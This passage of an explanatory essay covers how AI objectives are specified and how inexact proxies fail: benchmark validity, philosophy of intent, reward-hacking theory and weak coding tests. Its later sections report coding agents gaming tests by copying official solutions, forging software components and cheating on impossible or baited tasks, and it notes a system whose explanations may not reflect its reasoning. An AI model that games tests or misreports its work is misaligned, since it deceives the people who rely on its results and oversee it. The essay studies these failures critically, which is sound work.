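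"Harmless" and "helpful" are more like the diameter of the disc. A developer might define a harmless answer as one that gives no help with violence, fraud or self-harm. This definition is precise enough for a request for bomb-making instructions, but not for a novelist who wants a convincing poisoning scene or a nurse who asks which dose of a drug is lethal. The developer can add a rule for novelists and another for nurses, but then has to decide who counts as a nurse and how to verify that a user is one.

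### What a test of harmlessness measures

Psychologists have long faced this difficulty with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They say a test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores are evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. They can check whether the test covers every important aspect of the trait, whether its scores predict what people do outside the test, and whether the scores correlate with other tests of the same trait but not with tests of different traits. When two tests meant to measure the same trait disagree, either one of them is bad or one name covers two things, as with the micrometer and the ring.

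*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and recorded what each one was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the thing measured has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41% of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition. Definitions in tests of alignment were often contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests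 to compare results.

The reviewers' own categories are also imprecise. When a second reviewer assessed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but many benchmarks would still lack a settled target even after a generous allowance for error.

A benchmark can still be useful when the definition behind it is contested. Bean and colleagues advise authors to state which definition they have chosen and, if they cannot say exactly what it includes, to say what it excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. An author could also stipulate that "harmless" means refusing every request on a fixed list. That objective would be exact, but a model could meet it and still harm people by complying with requests that are not on the list.

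### When experts disagree

Experts can perhaps recognise good examples of a quality even when the word for it is vague. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this for research proposals in AI safety. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 135 of them. Each proposal had four scorers, who rated it first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

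Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement. It reached 68% only when Baig and colleagues kept just the preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence afterwards. For the benchmark, they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores. They estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with the resulting 92 labels 77% of the time. This estimate covers 85 of the pairs and excludes ties, and they think it is slightly too low. A model that agreed with every label would match particular researchers more closely than their colleagues do.

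Part of the remaining disagreement may be error. An AI model sorted the recorded discussions by what had caused each disagreement:

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | A clearer prompt |
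| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | Reading that work |
| They made different predictions, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Experiments, in time |
| They weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently | 21% | A decision about the weights |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unknown |

Only the different weights look like definitional uncertainty. Two researchers can agree on every fact about a proposal and still disagree about whether it is better than another, because the meaning of "better" does not determine how much weight novelty should get. More care or knowledge might remove the causes of at least half of the disagreements.

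We can't tell from the 77% figure which kind of disagreement is left. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each researcher finds it 87% of the time, independently of the others. Two researchers will then agree in 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, of cases. Now suppose 54% of the pairs have an answer that everyone sees and the other 46% have no right answer, so people choose at random. Two researchers will agree in 54% of cases plus half of 46%, which is also 77%. Asking a hundred researchers about each pair would distinguish the two cases, because in the second case many pairs would split the researchers about evenly. But researchers could also split evenly on a hard question that has a right answer.

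Disagreement between people also differs from vagueness in one person's intent. Researchers might each have a definite standard for good research and still disagree because their standards differ. A developer who wanted to train a model on their judgements would then have to decide whose standard to use.

### Three views of intent

Suppose a researcher estimates b for a single owner, to separate one person's intent from disagreement between people. She uses three careful methods: offering the owner trades between rooms and vases, asking what the owner would pay for a clean room and for an intact vase, and watching how much care the owner takes when cleaning the house herself. The estimates are 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, and each method gives the same result when the researcher repeats it.

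One interpretation is that the owner has a definite b and at least two of the methods are slightly wrong. This fits the fact that people often discover what they wanted all along, since they can be wrong about what they want only if there is a fact about what they want. An owner who approves a formula and then sees the robot break an heirloom may say that the formula was wrong, not that she has changed her mind. Whoever wrote the CLEVER specification that decrypted a message instead of encrypting it had a clear intent and failed to express it.

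However, this works best where she has a ready answer. She may never have thought about a trade that depends on whether b is 3.0 or 3.1, and her answer may depend on how someone asks her. Deciding which answer expresses her real intent would then require deciding which way of asking is right, and there may be no fact about her that settles this.

A second interpretation is that her intent is partly indeterminate, so every b from 2.8 to 3.2 fits it equally well. The disc is a good argument for this view, because careful, repeatable methods can disagree even when none is faulty. The view also explains why she is certain that a vase is worth more than two rooms and less than four, but hesitates at three.

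If this is right, there is a limit to how exactly the robot's objective can be specified. Suppose the robot can clean six extra rooms by breaking two vases. With b = 2.8 the trade gains 0.4, and with b = 3.2 it loses 0.4. Whether the robot accepts or refuses, it does 0.4 worse than the alternative under one acceptable reading of her intent, so nobody can certify its choice to a tolerance of 0.1 under every acceptable reading. For sixty rooms and twenty vases, the difference is 4. Some choices are still exact, because at every value of b in the range, breaking one vase is a net loss for two extra rooms and a net gain for four.

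The trouble with this view is that it is hard to tell where the indeterminacy begins. If the range runs from 2.8 to 3.2, it is hard to say why 2.79 is definitely wrong. Differing answers don't prove that the objective is indeterminate, since some of the researchers in the TASTE study disagreed only because one of them had misread a page. People can also use "the intent was vague" to excuse a careless specification.

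On the third interpretation, the owner has no b until she decides on one or accepts a procedure for choosing it. Institutions often turn vague aims into definite rules this way, as when courts decide whether a skateboard is a vehicle or committees decide what counts as a planet. Mari and colleagues take this view of their own dispute. They say the term "measurement uncertainty" has no built-in meaning to discover, so people have to decide how to define it, although the rules of terminology keep the decision from being arbitrary.

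But a decision can be final without being right. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), pointed out that players accept a scorer's rulings as final and still say that some are mistaken. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Likewise, if the owner's intent were whatever a questionnaire produced, its result could never be wrong, which is hard to believe. Supporters of the third view can reply that only a good procedure counts, but then they need a standard for good procedures, and the obvious one is whether the procedure correctly identifies what the owner wants.

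The three views can apply to different parts of the same objective. A user who asks for duplicates to be removed from a list of numbers usually knows whether she wants to keep one copy of each, so she has a definite intent that a programmer could get wrong. But she may never have thought about the order of the results, as in some of the CLEVER tasks that had two reasonable readings. In that case, either order is acceptable until she decides, and a specification that allows both matches her intent better than one that picks for her.

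### Plus and quus

A well-known argument in philosophy threatens the first view even for simple arithmetic. Saul Kripke presented it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) as his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, and now works out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5, because what she has always meant by it is "quus":

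x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both rules. Likewise, the owner's tests cannot distinguish a robot that penalises broken vases everywhere from one that penalises them in every tested room but not in the attic.

When researchers infer a reward function from behaviour, several may fit, but one of them could still be the person's own. Kripke's sceptic goes further and claims to find no fact that makes "plus" what the woman meant, even when he may examine everything about her, including her thoughts. If she remembers telling herself to count two heaps together, he asks what she meant by "count". If she says that she would always have answered 125, he replies that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so the answer she would give does not determine which answer is correct. She would also give no answer for numbers too long to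 read in a lifetime.

As Kripke reads him, Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact about the woman alone. Other people say that she means addition because her answers agree with theirs, and they would correct her if she said 5. This is close to the third view of intent, except that the community takes the place of the procedure.

David Lewis replied in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that what a person means by a word depends partly on how she has used it and partly on which properties and rules are more natural than others. Among the rules that fit her use, the more natural ones are better candidates for what she means, so addition is a better candidate than quus, which has an arbitrary break at 57. Naturalness limits the candidates, much as assumptions do when finitely many tests are conclusive. Sceptics can ask why a rule's naturalness should affect what someone means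 by a word.

Even if Lewis is right, his reply works better for arithmetic than for a household robot's objective. Addition is far more natural than quus, but a penalty of 3.0 is no more natural than a penalty of 3.1. Naturalness also doesn't settle whether a harmless chatbot helps the novelist with her poisoning scene.

If the sceptic is right, however, the problem affects not only intent but also the rules of chess and the words and symbols in which engineers write specifications. People still agree that 68 + 57 is 125, and they can check a sorting program against a shared understanding of "ascending order". The argument therefore gives no reason to think that a chatbot's objective is less determinate than arithmetic. Evidence for that would have to come from cases where people who share a language and the relevant facts still give different answers.

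### The Specification Trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that formal objectives for AI, including reward functions, written constitutions and models learned from people's preferences, cannot by themselves keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable, meets new situations and acts more independently. Spizzirri considers this a deeper problem than vagueness and calls it a ceiling, below which such methods are still useful. The argument combines three older ideas from philosophy.

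David Hume observed that facts about what is the case do not entail what ought to be, so records of people's choices cannot establish what an AI system ought to do. This has less bearing on whether a specification is exact, because what the system's owner wants is a fact about her, and a specification can match it even if she ought to want something else. Hume's observation matters more if the developer's intent is "do what is right", because a survey of people's wishes would not be enough to establish what that is.

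The second idea comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function ranks any two outcomes or rates them equal. Spizzirri argues that if some outcomes can't be ranked, the "true utility function" that some methods try to estimate does not exist. A specification could leave some pairs unranked, but Spizzirri replies that a system still has to choose between them when it acts.

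That reply is weak for a single choice. If the owner does not rank two options, either choice is consistent with her intent, although she may lose something she values both ways. The reply is stronger for a series of choices. Suppose she cannot rank a Saturday with her mother against a Saturday at the sea. Cake would improve the visit, but not enough for her to prefer it to the sea. A scheduling program might swap the visit with cake for the sea, and then swap the sea for a visit without cake. Each swap is consistent with her intent, but together they leave her with a plan she likes less than the original. The specification needs a further rule, such as never moving to a plan that is worse than one the program has already given up. Berlin's pluralism is therefore a good reason not to write every objective as a single reward function, but it does not rule out an exact specification in another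 form.

Spizzirri's third idea is that an AI system can make its own objective ambiguous by changing the world. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either that an explanation is clear or that it also reflects the system's actual reasoning, and people who rate the answers cannot reliably tell which kind of explanation they are reading.

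This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it shows that definitional uncertainty can grow after a specification is finished, so a certificate that was valid when developers issued it may not stay valid. But the example also supports the view that people have definite intents. Most people who ask for an explanation want a true one, and would say they had wanted one all along. If so, the intent was clear and only the wording was imprecise. The problem is also much smaller for objectives such as sorting a list, since nothing the program does will change what "ascending order" means.

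Spizzirri adds that solving any one of the three problems requires solving the others first. Researchers can learn values from data only if the data converge, which plural values prevent. They can weigh plural values against one another only if they have grounds for the weights, which data cannot supply. They also need concepts that stay the same to write either solution down.

A circle like this makes progress difficult, but not necessarily impossible. Scientists who wanted to check that mercury expands evenly with temperature needed a thermometer they could already trust. Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got round this problem in the 1840s. Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another and preferred the type whose readings agreed best. This let him reject bad instruments without assuming a good one,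 though it did not prove that the readings were true. People who set objectives can do something similar by comparing several ways of asking what someone wants, but as the 50p coin shows, one method can give consistent answers and still miss an ambiguity.

Spizzirri would rather create conditions in which an AI system develops values through interaction, much as children do. Spizzirri concedes that developers would still have to specify the training environment and the criteria for success, and that checking whether the resulting values are genuine would be at least as hard as checking specified ones. Developers who want a certificate would therefore gain little by switching, and would no longer have a written objective to compare with what they intended.

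## How much a small error in the objective matters

A small error in an AI system's objective can do harm because the system searches for whatever scores highest, and the error can give a very high score to something the developer didn't want. A steel disc that is a hundredth of a millimetre out of round is less likely to cause trouble, because it still fits most holes and nobody turns it to find the angle at which it jams.

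Researchers call the objective a system actually optimises a *proxy* for the intended one. An inexact proxy can be harmless or disastrous, depending on where its errors lie and how hard the system optimises it.

### Proxies that reverse a preference

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a policy that scores better on the proxy could be worse by the intended reward. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the values of a policy π under the two functions, this means that for some π and π′

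J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A tie under one of the functions does not count as a reversal.

In their example, a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the robot can only clean a room completely or not at all, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because the one room it ignores can never outweigh a room it counts. Changing the value of one room can be enough to make a proxy hackable. If the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room reverses none of her preferences. If she values the kitchen at 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

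Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that if the robot may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, then every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equal. They also proved that if the robot has only finitely many policies, and at least two of them behave differently, then every reward function has an inexact proxy that reverses none of its rankings and does not rate all policies equal. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, for example, there are only finitely many policies that involve no randomness.

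The household robot's three plans show why randomness matters. On a graph with rooms cleaned on the horizontal axis and vases broken on the vertical axis, the slow plan is at (6, 0), the careful plan at (4, 0) and the hasty plan at (6, 1). For any penalty b, plans of equal worth lie on a straight line, and changing b tilts the line. With the owner's b = 3, the line through the careful plan passes to the right of the hasty plan, so the hasty plan is worse. With b = 1, the line passes to the left, so the hasty plan is better. As b falls from 3 to 1, the line must pass through the hasty plan, which it does at b = 2, where the two plans tie.

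| Plan | Rooms | Vases | Worth at b = 3 | Worth at b = 2 | Worth at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hasty | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hasty nine days in ten, otherwise slow | 6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

If the robot has only the first three plans, b = 2 is a safe inexact proxy. It ties two plans that the owner ranks differently, but it reverses none of the owner's rankings. If the robot can also mix plans at random, its options fill the triangle between the three points. The lines for b = 2 and b = 3 through the careful plan enclose a thin wedge of this triangle. Each plan inside the wedge is better than the careful plan under one penalty and worse under the other. The mixed plan in the last row is one of these. A few separate points can all lie outside a wedge, but a filled-in region always overlaps it, however small the angle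 between the lines. The same argument works in more dimensions, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state.

Reversals remain even if we ignore bad policies, because the policies whose proxy score is within some fixed distance of the best also fill a region.

This standard is so demanding that a robot with b = 2.999 fails it, but failing may not matter much. A robot with b = 2 that optimises fully will still choose the slow plan, the owner's favourite, so she loses nothing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Some reversals involve policies that no search would find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward function might give less reward for solving climate change than for cleaning a plate, but this hardly matters because the robot is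 unlikely to solve climate change by accident. In earlier experiments that Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite, hand-made proxies led to hacking in five settings out of nine.

The result for finite sets is also of limited use. It guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but finding b = 2 required knowing the owner's b and all three plans. Skalse, Howe and colleagues recommend using a learned reward function only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

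### A small average error

Hackability does not measure the size of an error. Developers who train a reward model on human judgements usually know something about that size, because they can measure the model's average error on fresh examples of the same kind. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out when developers can conclude from a low average error that a system optimising the model will have low regret.

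Let D(s, a) be the share of the data in which the system takes action a in state s. A reward model's error is its average distance from the true reward over these data, as a fraction of the range between the highest and lowest true rewards. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues call the data *safe*, for a given error limit ε and regret limit L, if fully optimising any reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below L.

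Their first theorem is encouraging. If every action in every state has some share of the data, however small, then for any limit L there is an error small enough to make the data safe. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × d × L

where d is the smallest share of any action, the range of J is the difference in value between the best and worst policies, and the range of R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

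The second, more discouraging result is that, for ε and L fixed in advance, the data are unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and takes only actions that together make up less than ε of the data. This is because a reward model can overrate exactly those actions and still have an average error within ε.

Suppose a robot decides each morning how to clean the kitchen floor. It can mop, sweep or use the garden hose, which floods the kitchen. The hose appears in one in a thousand training examples, and the reward model's score for it is badly wrong.

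| Action | Share of data | Intended reward | Learned reward | Contribution to average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sweep | 39.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hose | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0011 |

The average error is about 0.1%, but the robot still floods the kitchen every morning because flooding has the highest learned reward, 1.1. Its regret is 1, the worst possible. A tester who drew 300 examples from the same data would have a 74% chance of never seeing the hose.

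The robot faces the same choice every day, so the range of J is the range of R divided by 1 − γ, and the condition reduces to ε < d × L/√2. To guarantee a regret below one half, the average error must be below about 0.00035, about a third of its actual value. The formula is somewhat stricter than necessary here, because the hose ties with the mop only if the model overrates the hose by 1, which alone adds 0.001 to the average error. With any smaller average error, the robot would not use the hose.

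If only one example in a million involves the hose, the same misjudgement adds just 0.0000011 to the average error. Whatever tolerance a developer sets in advance, an action can be rare enough that a large error on it stays within that tolerance. A low average therefore rules out large errors only for actions that are common in the data. Dividing the average error by an action's share of the data gives the largest error that action could have, which is why the smallest share d appears in the formula. For an average error of 0.0011 and a share of 0.001, the largest possible error is 0.0011/0.001 = 1.1.

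More data about hoses would fix this robot, but a chatbot has too many rare actions for data to cover. In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Training data will contain few of these, so a reward model could rate them highly while barely increasing its average error. Adding examples of that style would still leave other languages, codes and spellings uncovered. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no actions in common, then no data are safe. For instance, with ε = 0.01 and a hundred harmful styles, at least one style must make up 1% or less of the data.

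When companies train chatbots on human feedback, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from a starting policy. Fluri and colleagues show that, with this penalty and a low enough error, the trained policy will generally be better than the starting one. But even with the penalty, for any fixed error, the data can be unsafe if the worst policy's actions are rare enough.

All these results concern the worst case. One bad reward model is enough for the data to count as unsafe, even if training would almost never produce it. Fluri notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and calls the results only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses. A network that has learned that people dislike wet carpets might well judge the hose correctly without having seen it in training. But the theorem shows that a developer cannot determine from the average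 error whether the network has learned this.

### When approximate is good enough

The robot with the hose failed because of a single large error. If every error is small, a system that optimises the objective can do only limited damage. If a formula's score for each plan is off by at most e, the robot can pick the wrong plan only if the formula scores that plan too high or the best one too low, each by at most e, so the owner loses at most 2e. If b is 2.9 instead of 3 in a house with five vases, the formula is off by at most 0.5, and the loss is at most 1 however well the robot plans. For a reward function that is off by at most δ at each step, the corresponding limit is 2δ/(1 − γ), or 0.2 if δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.9.

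This guarantee holds for an inexact objective even under unlimited optimisation. It suits objectives built from a few quantities the system can measure reliably, with weights people know to within a narrow range. It is unsuitable for an objective that relies on a neural network to count broken vases in camera images, because nobody can say how wrong the network might be on images outside its training data.

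Another way to limit the damage is to optimise less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues mention *quantilization*, in which a system chooses at random among the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the best one. Suppose the robot ranks its training examples by learned reward and copies one at random from the top tenth. The hose examples all rank first, but they are only 0.1% of the data and so 1% of the top tenth. The robot therefore floods the kitchen on 1% of mornings instead of all of them, and its regret falls from 1 to 0.01. In general, choosing from the top tenth can make a rare action at most ten times as common as it was in the data. Three or four floods a year may still be too many, and the method assumes that the behaviour in the data was mostly acceptable.

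### Goodhart's law and early stopping

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied a precise version in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which optimising a proxy first raises the intended reward and then lowers it. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and random mazes of states, and gave each one a random intended reward. They then optimised proxies at various distances from that reward, with increasing pressure. The intended reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, optimising the wrong proxy fully did at least as well as optimising it less. These rates depend on how the researchers drew the rewards, so they don't predict how often an objective written by a person would fail.

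The explanation is geometric. Policies fill a region with flat sides, like the triangle above but usually with many more dimensions, and each reward function increases fastest in one direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the intended reward's, following it improves both rewards at first. At the edge of the region, optimization has to turn and follow the edge, and the new direction may reduce the intended reward. Each further turn brings the same risk.

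Someone who can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the two directions can stop in time. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a step is safe for every reward function within that angle if the proxy's gain, divided by the distance the policy moves, is at least

sin θ × (length of the proxy)

The plane of rooms and vases illustrates this. The owner gains 1 for a room and loses 3 for a vase, so her direction is (1, −3). A robot with b = 1 has the direction (1, −1), which is √2 long. The angle between them is about 27°, so the threshold is 0.447 × √2, or 0.63. Moving from the careful plan to the slow one gains 2 by the robot's formula over a distance of 2, or 1 per unit, so the robot may go ahead. Moving from the careful plan to the hasty one gains 1 over a distance of √5, or 0.45 per unit, so the robot has to stop and avoids the mistake without ever learning that b is 3.

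The rule also blocks some good steps. Suppose the robot could save two vases by leaving one more room dirty. This gains 1 by its own formula and 5 by the owner's, but the gain per unit of distance is again only 0.45. The rule forbids the step because penalties of 1/3 and 3 are equally far in angle from the robot's own, and an owner with b = 1/3 would lose by the trade. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the intended reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

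A related method trains for the worst case over several candidate rewards. If the owner's b might be 1, 2 or 3, the careful plan is worth 4 in every case, while the hasty plan is worth 5, 4 or 3. A robot trained this way picks the careful plan, because its worst case is 4 rather than 3. Karwowski and colleagues showed how to do this for all reward functions of a given size within the angle θ, by subtracting a penalty from the proxy. In the resulting problem, every local maximum is also a global maximum.

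Both methods need much less than an exact objective, but they need a correct limit on its error. If θ is too small, early stopping may do no better than unlimited optimisation. If none of the candidate rewards penalises breaking a vase in the attic, preparing for the worst of them won't protect it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, which has all the sampling and judgement difficulties discussed earlier.

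### Programs that pass the tests and are wrong

Coding agents provide the most evidence about inexact objectives in practice, because developers routinely train them and choose between them by counting passed tests. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, an agent receives a description of a real problem in an open-source program and writes a *patch*, a change to the code. The patch counts as successful if it passes hidden tests, mostly taken from the human programmers' own fix. The programmers wrote those tests to check that fix, not to separate every correct fix from every wrong one.

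Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how much stronger tests change the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. They used language models to write tests for parts of the code that the original tests missed. They also had models invent subtly wrong patches that still passed, then wrote tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

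In one task, the agent had to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, gives a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, and the original test used a text password. Twenty-five patches passed that test but would fail on other kinds of password, such as a number, because they don't convert them to text.

Other audits give different rates. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on the same benchmark in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, compare 33 such studies and tests but decline to combine their rates, because each depends on which patches the researchers examined and how they decided which were wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues also warn that extra tests can reject valid patches. In one study they describe, 45 of 177 correct patches differed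 from the developers' own code. Some of the 2,184 patches that the new tests rejected may therefore be acceptable.

Tests that are too strict are also a large problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. By July the company had withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, many because their tests require details that are not in the instructions. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault they named most often was tests that check too little, while the company's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

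The most thorough repair came in October, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* by Dan, Da and colleagues (2026). They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails, which is the same as asking for an exact specification. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. About half of these had faults in the grading set-up, 141 had tests that required something the instruction left out, and another 34 had insufficient tests. One of these 34 tasks was to add a cache, a store of recent results, but the tests covered only how it handled errors, so a cache that never stored or found anything would have passed.

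To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original solved the task from the text alone, and the solution had to pass the hidden tests. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Some of the earlier failures were evidently caused by flaws in the benchmark. But the engineers wrote almost no new tests, so a wrong patch can still pass wherever the audits missed a gap in the tests.

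### Longer programs and harder searches

Passing the tests becomes a less reliable sign that a program does its job as the program gets larger. In the SpecBench experiments described earlier, Zhao and colleagues used the visible tests to check single features and the held-back tests to check combinations of them. In the bad cases, the gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and reached 100 percentage points for those above 25,000. Length explains only part of the variation, but the trend is about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length.

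Most of these failures were not deliberate. In a typical one, an agent built a database that could join tables, group rows and filter groups. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-back tests, because the parts did not share information and queries that used all three failed. More capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and held-back tests, but every model had some gap.

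Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but increased it for a C compiler by 25 points. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem in automatic repair tools that predate language models. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, and letting the tools consider more candidates led to fewer correct repairs, because they accepted a wrong patch first.

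### Passing tests and passing proofs

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues (2026) examined how many programs that pass their tests also have a proof of correctness, using two sets of small tasks in Lean, Verina and VeriBench. A model wrote each program from a formal specification. If the program passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 attempts to prove it wrong.

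| Model and task set | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

The last column measures how often a user would have had to rely on the tests alone, not how many programs were wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct, and every one they inspected was. Both models are well behind the current ones, and AI systems have since produced Lean proofs of far harder statements, so a repeat would probably leave fewer programs unproved.

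Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote formal specifications for six real bugs that had got past the tests of widely used programs. One was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The faulty function lists the *derangements* of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself, so for the input 1, 0 it accepted 1, 0, in which nothing has moved. Any test that used a sorted input would have missed the bug.

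The specification requires every rearrangement that the function accepts to be a derangement, and a proof attempt against the faulty code produces the counterexample. But the specification doesn't require the function to accept anything, so code that rejected every rearrangement would also satisfy it. The researchers deliberately left out this requirement because they only wanted to catch the known bug.

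### Agents that exploit their tests

Most of the wrong programs discussed so far were genuine attempts whose errors the tests missed. An agent can also aim directly at passing the tests. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved in the original SWE-Bench Pro. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The model could apparently have solved about two-thirds of them without copying, but the tests could not distinguish a solution it had worked out from one it had looked up.

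Blocking the internet led to other tricks. Some agents, including Opus 5 and Gemini, forged a software component they could not download, so that the tests passed on the agent's own machine. Dan and colleagues now copy each patch to a clean machine and run the tests there, which exposes forged components outside the patch. They have to search for forgeries inside a patch separately.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on what the task allows:

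- *Impossible tasks.* *ImpossibleBench* (2025) introduced tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that any pass must be a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20% when the instructions discouraged cheating. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45% and 37.5%.
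- *Planted shortcuts.* *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks that they could do honestly but that also contained a shortcut to a high score. Judges counted 57.1% of the runs as cheating. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid.
- *Ordinary tasks.* *TensorBench* (2026) covers 1,393 runs on tasks in a software framework for numerical computing, with no planted temptation. Two language models looked for weakened tests, empty patches and similar tricks. For five of the seven agents, the rate was 1.5% or less. The exceptions were Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1.

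The high rates come from experiments designed to provoke cheating, so they show what an agent may do when a gap in the test suite is easier to find than the solution, not how often agents cheat in everyday use. Training can make cheating more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models with and without extra reinforcement learning and, according to Zhao and colleagues, finds that this training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

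## Arguments that general certification is impossible

Stronger tests and proofs catch many wrong programs, but each covers only some systems or some inputs. Several researchers claim to have proved that no method can certify AI systems in general. "In general" can mean that one procedure works for every system, or that a certificate for one system covers every input. The proof about the sorting program is general only in the second sense, because it covers every list but no other program. Most of the impossibility theorems rule out only a single procedure that works for every system.

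Most of these impossibility arguments also concern whether anyone can check a system against a given specification. Fewer concern whether a specification can match the intent behind it, and those need different mathematics.

### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

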